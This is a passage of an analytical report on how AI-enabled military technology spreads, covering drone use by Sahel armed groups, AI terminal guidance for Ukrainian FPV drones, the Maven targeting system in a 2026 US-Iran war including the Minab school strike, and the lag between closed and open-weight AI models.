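Among the complements, the groups have found instruction easier to get than a steady supply of drones. One course and a few visiting trainers may have provided much of the instruction they needed, but every drone has to cross a desert and survive the heat. The groups also needed infantry. In the simulation, combined assaults make up 16 per cent of attacks on military bases and cause 65 per cent of the expected deaths. Ground fighters were also essential at Niamey and Kidal.

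The states have responded weakly to the drones themselves. They bought little counter-drone equipment and few small drones of their own, and relied instead on air strikes and Russian help. Poverty is one explanation, but $2 million is not a large sum to protect the air base that holds most of a country's aircraft. Slow organisation probably matters too, as it did in Myanmar before Operation 1027.

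In Mali, JNIM and the FLA are stronger against the government than they were in 2023. We can't say how much of this is due to drones, because UN peacekeepers left in the same period and the two groups began to fight together. Their gains are also recent. Only seven months have passed since the April offensive, and Myanmar's army did not begin retaking many towns until more than a year after Operation 1027.

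## Ukraine: AI guidance for cheap drones, and whether it spreads to armed groups

Human pilots flew nearly all the small drones described so far, and Myanmar's rebels lost much of their advantage once the army could jam the radio link between pilot and drone. In Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, both armies jam each other's drones on a much larger scale, and both now use AI that lets a drone finish its attack after losing the link. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. The more immediate question for armed groups is whether they can get the simpler software that Ukraine already fits to drones costing a few hundred dollars.

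### What terminal guidance does

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small module that adds terminal guidance to an FPV drone. It costs between $150 and $620, according to Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy by radio, finds a target on the video screen and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks the target through its camera and steers towards it without needing the pilot's signal. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, says the TFL-1 covers the final 400 to 500 metres. The pilot still has to fly the drone to within that range and choose the target.

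A drone is most vulnerable to jamming in those last few hundred metres. Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor reports that jammers are now common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, so a drone often flies straight towards one. Terrain can also block the signal. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

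Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming too, but Carnegie AI Safety notes that the cable can tangle and that shortages have made it expensive.

In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. DroneXL (2026) reported that by July 2026, factories were producing tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month. According to Trench Art, AI guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026. One of the longer-range models, the Hornet, can fly more than 200 kilometres, and Rozouvan (2026) reports that Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months.

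### How much guidance improves the hit rate

Most of the evidence comes from people who make the modules or use them. The Christian Science Monitor repeated estimates that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024. CSIS, a US think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported preliminary data from a single brigade. Defence Matters cited the company's own figures and noted that nobody had published independent test data.

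| Who supplied the figures | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS's interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| One brigade, preliminary data | 20% | 80% |
| Company figures | No rate given | Two to four times as many hits |

The sources mostly agree on the rate with guidance but disagree about the rate without it, so their estimates of the improvement vary widely. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold gain, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is only a doubling. New pilots probably gain the most.

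A hit rate also depends on which launches a unit counts. If jamming brings down half of the drones before they get close enough to lock on, and 80 per cent of the rest hit, only 40 per cent of all launches succeed. CSIS's figures probably include most of the earlier losses, because CSIS also finds that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But CSIS adds that precision is not very high, since Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to hit within a reasonable radius rather than at an exact point on the target.

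A commander in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Michael described mixed results from field tests of AI guidance, and Euromaidan Press concluded in March 2025 that human pilots were still better.

The best-controlled evidence is a test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran and described in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting the target at least twice.

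This result fits the claimed hit rates much better than a hit rate of 50 per cent. If every company's drones had hit half the time, six or more of the seven companies would have passed in only about 6 per cent of such tests, compared with about 70 per cent if the drones had hit 75 per cent of the time. However, the ministry doesn't say whether it jammed the drones, and it tested none without guidance, so the test is weak evidence of how much guidance adds in combat.

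The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during 2026. That could mean Ukraine fitted ten times as many modules, with no change in how often each drone hit.

Even a modest improvement in hit rate would cover the cost of guidance. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* gives a price of $448 for a complete drone with a TFL-1, so the $620 at the top of the range for modules must be for some other version. DroneXL reports that guidance adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost, which would put the same drone without guidance at about $390. Each hit would then cost about $2,600 in unguided drones at a hit rate of 15 per cent, and about $600 in guided drones at 75 per cent. A unit that already hits 40 per cent of the time without guidance would save less, because each hit costs it just under $1,000.

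Guidance also reduces the training pilots need. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Lyammouri and Milnes estimated that each pilot in the attack on Gao had needed about 480 hours of training. The figures aren't fully comparable, because someone still has to fly the drone to the area, but they suggest that guidance could help a group with few skilled pilots as much as a group whose enemy has jammers.

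### Coordinated drones and full autonomy

Ukrainian units also use software that coordinates several drones. Kempkey and colleagues, drawing on a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article, describe an operator choosing a target and the drones coordinating the strike among themselves. They call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. CSIS, working mostly with evidence from 2024, had found only small-scale experiments. The FLA might have needed far fewer pilots for its attack on Gao with such software.

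These groups of drones are still far from a fully autonomous swarm, which would find, choose and attack targets with no human input. A researcher from RUSI, a British defence think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones move together. Kempkey and colleagues found no fully autonomous swarm in operational use. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who calls the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles jobs such as tracking and navigation one at a time.

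In June 2026 Ukraine announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed in an engagement that was 95 per cent automated, from launch to impact. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the developer had gone from a prototype to this interception in less than a year. The operator clicked once. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because if that click authorises the attack, it matters more than flying the drone.

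The evidence on single drones that choose their own targets is more mixed. A Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, has described an experiment near Bakhmut in which drones lost contact with their operators, searched an area and attacked what they found. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays his account from New Scientist, dates the experiment to about two years earlier and reports that Ukraine has not adopted the technology widely.

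Russia may have gone further. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects targets by itself. In August 2026 Ukrainian officials blamed a fully autonomous Russian drone with an Nvidia chip for killing three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to TensorMax's *AI drone attack in Ukraine* (2026), a newsletter about the AI market. But a chip in the wreckage can only show what a drone was able to do, not whether a person had already marked the target.

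### What the cheap module depends on

Ukraine can sell an AI guidance module at a price any group could seemingly afford, a few hundred dollars, partly because it has a large industry to support it. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), more than 160 companies make FPV drones in the country and could together produce over 8 million a year. The Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, expected Ukraine to make about 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026.

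Both armies rely on foreign electronics. China has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, according to CSIS. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and report that Russia's Lancet uses Nvidia modules to recognise targets. A single supplier could therefore slow either army's drone production considerably, as China did to Myanmar's rebels.

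The software needs data from combat. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images because these models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. CSIS says the images come from the companies' own operations, social media and the defence ministry, which lets companies train on its data in a protected environment. The models need new images to stay accurate as Russian forces change their camouflage and decoys. UNITED24 Media says units can install a TFL-1 update in minutes.

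Leading states also benefit from this data. Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI, which it offers to defence contractors and armed forces. The footage is therefore helping to train the US military's systems too.

An armed group wouldn't need all of this. It might want a few hundred modules rather than tens of thousands a month, and it would need frequent updates only if its opponent worked hard to fool the software. CSIS also finds that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision software, which anyone can download. Making that software work in combat takes engineers, suitable chips and a lot of testing, but a group able to buy finished modules could avoid most of that work.

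### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz called this combination of cheapness and accuracy "precise mass" in *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs. In Horowitz's account, armies long relied on mass, meaning large numbers of fairly inaccurate weapons. Late in the twentieth century, the United States turned to precision, using fewer, expensive guided weapons. Cheap sensors, commercial manufacturing and AI now let a force have both, and they bring accurate long-range attack within reach of many more states and of militant groups.

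Armed groups can probably get precision more easily than mass. A 2026 RAND Corporation report, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, predicts that cheaper and more capable AI-enabled drones will favour the industrial powers that can produce them in quantity. The report calls this "affordable mass". It also predicts that sophisticated aircraft and ships will remain important. On this view, Ukraine, which can build millions of drones a year, gains much more from precise mass than a group that buys drones by the dozen.

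But better accuracy can make up for some of the shortage of drones. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, 25 drones with it score as many hits as 125 without it. That would appeal to a group like the FLA, which struggles to bring drones across the desert. The gain would probably be smaller in the Sahel than in Ukraine, because Sahelian armies rarely jam drones, so more should already get through without guidance. It would be larger for Myanmar's rebels, who face heavy jamming.

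The state can buy the same guidance modules. Suppose an armed group has 25 drones, the army has 1,000, and guidance raises the hit rate of both from 15% to 75%. The group's expected hits rise from about 4 to 19, and the army's from 150 to 750. The army still gets 40 times as many hits, and its lead grows from about 146 hits to 731. Guidance therefore helps the group relative to the state only if the state adopts it more slowly or uses it less well, or if the group needs just a few hits to achieve its aims.

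### What has left the war

In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues found that human skill, but not AI capability, had passed from war zones to armed groups. They write that this skill spreads through fighters who travel to a war to learn and through states that help their allies.

Their figures for Mexico show that Ukraine's influence is easy to overstate. Drug cartels there carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The largest proportional jump, from 5 to 107, came before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so the cartels must have started for other reasons. Reports that people with links to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones appeared only in July 2025.

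The totals are less certain than the trend. The figures from Kempkey and colleagues add up to 605 attacks in three and a half years, while NCITE, according to Small Wars Journal, counted only 221 from 2020 to 2025. The two counts probably cover different groups or different kinds of incident.

The infiltration remains an allegation. The Atlantic Council reports that Mexico's National Intelligence Center sent Ukraine's security service a memo warning that Spanish-speaking volunteers were seeking FPV training. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating the claims. Bensman returned to them in September 2026 in *How the Drug Lords Learned Drone War in Ukraine*. If the claims are true, the volunteers may have helped cartels use FPV drones better, but that can't explain why cartels started using drones.

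Cartels have some reason to want AI guidance. Small Wars Journal describes a technological race in which larger cartels attack military targets and look for ways around the Mexican army's jammers. It also says cartels already use FPV drones for one-way attacks. But Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* argues that criminal groups don't need precision for much of what they do. The CJNG cartel, for example, has regularly bombed rural areas of Michoacán from drones, which takes little accuracy. Groups that fight an army directly are therefore likely to want guidance most.

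Small Wars Journal also lists AI among what has helped cartels improve their drone capabilities, along with open media and training from groups linked to Russia's Wagner organisation. This appears to mean AI as a source of knowledge rather than AI on board a drone, so it doesn't contradict Kempkey and colleagues.

Ukraine reportedly gave direct help to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that Ukraine sent about 150 FPV drones and some 20 experienced operators, and that this aid played only a modest role. HTS had been making its own drones since 2019. The number of drones sent also suggests a modest role, because Ukraine can produce 150 in minutes at its stated capacity of over 8 million a year.

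Among armed groups, Mali's FLA has perhaps the closest reported contact with Ukrainian drone specialists. According to the Egmont Institute, these specialists are training FLA fighters to use drones controlled through optical fibre, although Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups. If the report is right, the FLA has access to the world's most experienced users of AI guidance but is learning to avoid jamming with a cable instead. A cable needs no software updates or special chips, which may make it the easier choice for a small force.

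The main claim that AI-equipped drones have already reached an armed group concerns ISWAP, Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad. The Egmont Institute wrote in April 2026 that, according to a UN report from February, ISWAP had been building up drones from imported parts, using offline AI tools that help them evade detection and jamming. The UN's *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da'esh)* (2026), published in February, does describe ISWAP importing and reassembling drone parts, but that passage doesn't mention AI. In the next paragraph, the report says Islamic State and its affiliates used AI primarily for propaganda, and that recent advances were "not a step change in operational capability".

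UN experts reached the same conclusion about terrorist groups' use of AI in the report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026). They also noted seven ISWAP drone attacks between January and October 2025, up from one in all of 2024, but this increase isn't evidence that AI guided the drones.

Neither the earlier UN reports nor the commentary since August overturns what Kempkey and colleagues found. Still, the lack of observed cases is fairly weak evidence that none exist. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or software steered the last 400 metres, and the explosion may destroy the module investigators would need to examine. The FLA's adjustable "lock" on moving targets is one case that remains unclear.

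State sponsors seem the most likely route for AI guidance to reach armed groups in quantity. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons. Russia's use of Iranian designs in Ukraine has produced improvements that Iran later built into weapons for the Houthis and Hezbollah. According to Frontliner, a Shahed with a camera and an AI module first appeared in combat in June 2025. If Russia shares that module with Iran, Iran could pass it to the Houthis, who would not need to develop their own.

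Capturing a drone would probably help a group less. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the AI software much harder to reverse engineer. The United States copied a captured Shahed to make its own one-way attack drone, the LUCAS, but that took an advanced arms industry.

### The four questions

At about the same time, Ukraine and Russia both gained drones that can survive jamming at the end of an attack. Ukrainian developers demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and Russia first presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with similar guidance, that June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. No armed group is confirmed to have acquired similar drones in the roughly two and a half years since, whereas JNIM took about two years to copy ordinary FPV drones. But large-scale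 use of AI guidance began only in 2025, so armed groups may not be behind that pace yet.

Ukraine needed substantial complements to AI guidance. It had to build an industry and keep its software ahead of Russian countermeasures. For an armed group, the most important complement may be a supplier of finished modules. Cronin's theory predicts that a market for these modules will appear, because they are cheap, portable and simple to use.

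Russia responded with AI-guided drones of its own. Jamming still matters, because guidance helps only after the drone has come close enough to lock on to its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 3, 2026* (2026) judged that Ukrainian jamming and other defences were limiting Russia's ability to use drones on the same scale as before. It suggested that Russia might therefore be turning to glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance.

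In 2026, Ukraine started to regain more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, credits a combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* agrees that better use of drones helped, but attributes much more of the change to better coordination between drones, infantry, artillery and other weapons. The analyst's explanation fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation.

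Ukraine's experience is evidence against the idea that only the United States and China can gain an advantage from military AI. It is much weaker evidence about armed groups, because Ukraine is a state with factories, foreign backers and a large army. Until a group is known to have used AI guidance, we can't say whether any advantage it gained would last once its opponent bought the same module.

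## The United States in the 2026 Iran war: AI targeting by a leading state

The AI that the United States used against Iran in 2026 is much harder to copy than Ukraine's guidance modules, because it depends on satellites, aircraft and data that few states have. If AI strengthens leading states, the effect should be easiest to see in this war.

### From sensor to strike order

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for signs of militants. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested.

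The Pentagon was collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

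An attack planned with Maven goes through four steps:

1. The software puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst accepts or rejects the label.
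3. The user picks a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes the traditional process for planned strikes, in which a lawyer advises the commander, one department turns the target database into a war plan, and another turns the plan into orders for aircraft up to two days ahead. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

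Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, though the Pentagon has ordered its removal after a dispute over terms of use. Analysts can question the model in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. An unnamed intelligence official quoted by CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

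In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A real enemy would have made the work harder, but even a tenth of that reduction would be large.

Maven reduces the need for analysts, but it still depends on almost everything else an advanced military has. Satellites and aircraft have to find the target, secure links have to carry the data, and a missile has to be within range. The United States had about 50,000 service members in and around the Middle East in March 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

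Even the Pentagon struggles with organisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar software could help supply ammunition and plan air missions. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets. Horowitz's theory emphasises this kind of barrier, which money alone doesn't remove.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

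The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and the joint attack killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By 11 March, US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets.

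CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But it's unclear how many of those targets Maven found. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Even if US forces hit all of these, much of the first day's total may have come from other sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that CENTCOM maintains a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps find moving or unknown targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

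After the first day, US forces hit about 410 targets a day until 11 March, and then about 290 a day until the 38th day. If Maven could still propose targets in seconds, something else must have slowed the strikes, such as a shortage of weapons, aircraft or targets worth hitting. President Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target". According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, was reportedly telling Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

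Maven's main benefit was therefore probably that it saved time. If CSIS's tenfold figure is right and the older methods allowed about 100 targets a day, 13,000 targets would have taken 130 days instead of 38. That would have given Iran three more months to move its launchers and repair its bases.

AI also made the attacks safer for American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who said threat warnings now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

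### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Other reports put the dead at up to 175. The school had once been part of a military base, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have learned from the internet that it was a school.

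Trump suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of American cruise missile that hit the site, but no US official has offered evidence for this. Most accounts blame the United States, though they disagree about AI's role:

- **Old maps.** CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, as Klare reports it, was that US intelligence maps didn't show the building's conversion to a school, and that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision.
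- **Human error.** Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's sources thought the compound had probably been on CENTCOM's old list, and said that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
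- **Too much trust in AI.** In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

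All of these could be true. An analyst might have recorded the compound as a military base years earlier, Maven might have recommended it because of that record, and hurried reviewers might have approved it. The speed of the process would then have made the original mistake harder to catch, though the software wouldn't have caused it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

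The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision to strike. He is probably right, but we can't infer from this how carefully the person checked the recommendation.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March that could settle some of this. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, but they were still secret on 26 November. Meanwhile, CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. So CENTCOM seems to think AI can help prevent such mistakes, even if AI contributed to this one.

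### Will data return power to the superpowers?

The most direct argument that systems like Maven will entrench the leading states comes from Carnegie AI Safety, the newsletter that also describes Ukraine's TFL-1 module. The article names two mentors and an editor but no institution. Despite the newsletter's name, there is no evidence of a link to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and no confirmed connection to the Carnegie Mellon AI Safety Initiative, a university group. The argument is still worth considering on its merits.

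The newsletter acknowledges that cheap drones have helped weaker forces, such as Iran in its attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, but predicts that this will change when language models run on the drones themselves. Unlike terminal guidance, a language model could plan the route, find the target, choose how to attack and coordinate with other drones, and one person could direct the whole group in ordinary language.

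The newsletter argues that small models of this kind wouldn't help everyone, even though they would be cheap, because a model's decisions are only as good as its "context", meaning the information it receives about the battlefield. The United States and China collect far more of this information than anyone else. In the first strikes on Iran, data on a target may have had to leave the country, pass through Maven and return as an order, which could take hours. A drone already circling overhead could receive the data directly and attack within minutes. On this view, a rebel army could download the same model but would have much less information to give it.

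The argument's strongest point is that models are easier to copy than satellites. But no military is known to use drones of this kind, and the newsletter's conclusion depends on three assumptions that may be false.

One assumption is that the data can reach the drone. A drone that constantly needs outside data would again depend on a link that an enemy could jam, although the newsletter suggests that directional optical links might solve this.

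It also assumes that states keep their data to themselves. In the first week of the war, Russia was giving Iran intelligence on the location of US forces, according to officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The extent of the help was unclear, but Iran needed it because it had lost some of its own ability to find those forces. The United States shares data too. The Washington Institute reports that CENTCOM has used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets. Armed groups with state sponsors could get battlefield data from their sponsors, just as the Houthis got missiles. Groups without a sponsor would have more trouble, though they might buy some commercial satellite images.

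The third assumption is that both sides need equally good data. Finding a mobile missile launcher in a country the size of Iran takes far more information than finding an oil terminal, which can be located on a map. A weaker force can often choose targets that don't move or that have to pass through a narrow place.

Collecting more feeds also does little to prevent the defender's mistakes if nobody corrects the old records. The United States had more data than any other country, but it had the wrong information about a school with a public website.

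### Iran's drones and the Strait of Hormuz

The war shows how much a large advantage in data helped against cheap drones, but it can't test the newsletter's prediction about future drones.

AI targeting seemed to help the United States a lot at first. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war, and one drone attack in Kuwait killed six American troops. By 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Iran may have been saving some weapons, but US strikes on launch sites and stores probably explain much of the fall.

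Iran's attacks on shipping, by contrast, increased in October. A British maritime agency recorded 53 incidents in and around the strait from March to September, or fewer than eight a month, then 31 in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026). In August, Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* reported that tanker traffic had fallen by 90 per cent. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran keeps firing on tankers for transiting Hormuz despite hopes of peace* reported that at least 25 seafarers had died in the region between the start of the war and November.

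These numbers are compatible because closing a strait takes far fewer weapons than bombarding military bases. If Iran launched its first 2,000 drones over five days, it averaged 400 a day, and an 83 per cent cut would still leave 68 a day. The British agency's October total works out at one attack a day. Some attacks probably involved several weapons, and not all of those were drones, but the United States would still have had to destroy nearly all of Iran's launch capacity to make the route safe.

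Iran also needed little data to find its targets. The supertanker Gem No. 2 had been sitting off the coast of the United Arab Emirates for nearly five months with two million barrels of oil when what appeared to be an Iranian drone hit it. Moving ships are harder to find. To keep oil flowing, the United States and its partners had smaller tankers cross the strait with their tracking systems off and transfer their cargo to larger ships on the other side. Iran attacked tankers on that route too, and on 8 November it struck an Omani island there that has radar and satellite communications equipment. Iranian state media said the target was enemy navigation aids, so Iran may be trying to reduce its opponents' data as well as working around its own shortage.

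Still, Iran is a large state with its own arms industry and a coast along one of the world's main oil routes. Few armed groups have either, though the Houthis also have such a coast.

### What the strikes achieved

Cooper says the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The fall in drone and missile attacks in March supports his claim, but Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers in late November.

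The political results look worse. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. The deal that followed a few days later reopened the strait but included no nuclear agreement, so Turse regarded it as a return to the prewar situation. The deal did not last. On 7 July Iran fired on three commercial ships, an attack that a US official called a "gross violation" of the two countries' memorandum, according to *Iran strikes three vessels near Strait of Hormuz* (Brown and Harvey, 2026). Six days later the United States resumed its naval blockade of Iran. Khamenei's son now leads Iran. Trump and Vice President Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections.

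*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven can help a commander hit more targets, but it doesn't show whether hitting them will make the other government give in.

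This counts against the claim by Palantir's chief executive, reported by Al-Monitor, that a system able to cut the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran has faced such a system for nine months and can still cause major harm. The strongest form of the entrenchment prediction is not refuted, because it is about AI far more capable than Maven.

### A superpower copies a cheap drone

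The US first used the LUCAS, its copy of Iran's Shahed drone, in combat in the same war. Cooper said that Task Force Scorpion Strike had launched "countless" one-way attack drones in the opening strikes, according to GovCIO Media. The military hasn't said how many it used or what they hit, so their contribution is unknown.

The LUCAS is still relevant to diffusion, because a cheap design spread from a weaker state to a stronger one. Iraqi forces also copied Islamic State's quadcopters, and Myanmar's army bought the same drones as the rebels. The United States was slower than either, although it had far more money and engineers than Myanmar's army. It first used the LUCAS in combat about three and a half years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine.

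A leading state may lose little by adopting a cheap weapon late if it can combine it with better data. The LUCAS could take its targets from Maven, while Iran had to rely on damaged sensors and Russian help. If the United States builds many such drones, it could have both the numbers that made the Shahed useful and the information that Iran lacked. That would be a faster route to the outcome the newsletter predicts, and it wouldn't require a language model on the drone.

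### The four questions

The answer to the first question is mixed for a leading state. Maven gave the United States faster targeting with fewer staff, about nine years after the project began. But the United States wasn't the only country with AI targeting for long, since Israel has used AI to recommend targets for years and NATO allies use Maven itself. So far the capability has spread mainly to American allies, and no armed group is known to have anything comparable.

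Maven relied on satellites, aircraft, secure networks, trained staff and thousands of expensive weapons, a larger set of complements than in any earlier case. Most of these existed before Maven, and they explain much of why the United States could use it and others couldn't. They also limited Maven's usefulness, since faster recommendations helped little once few worthwhile targets remained.

Iran couldn't protect its bases or match American intelligence, so it shifted its attacks toward ships that were easy to find and expensive to protect. It also got help from Russia, as the Houthis did from Iran.

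The United States was far stronger than Iran before the war, and the strikes widened the gap in conventional forces. Yet it had less control over the Strait of Hormuz in November than before it attacked. An assessment in mid-March would have supported entrenchment much more strongly than one made after Iran had adapted. Early assessments of Islamic State and Myanmar's rebels were similarly too favourable to those groups.

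Maven might do better against armed groups than it did against Iran, because AI helps most with finding hidden and moving targets, and armed groups have few fixed sites. The Houthis are the closest thing to a test. They were gaining ground and attacking Riyadh in November despite American help with Saudi targeting, though we don't know how often the Saudis used that help.

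## Open-weight models: how long a lead in AI lasts

Armed groups have no satellites like those that supply Maven with data, but they can get something close to the language model inside it. Several companies publish open-weight models that match the best closed models of some months earlier. The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed frontier model and when it appears in an open-weight one. If the lag stays at a few months, armed groups will soon have access to much of what the leading states have. But if AI progresses fast enough, a few months could be enough for those states to keep widening their lead.

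### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple account of what happens to a lead as AI gets cheaper. They write an AI model's performance, *p*, as a function of the money its developer invests in compute, *i*:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* combines two steps. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so *f* rises over time and the same investment buys better performance each year.

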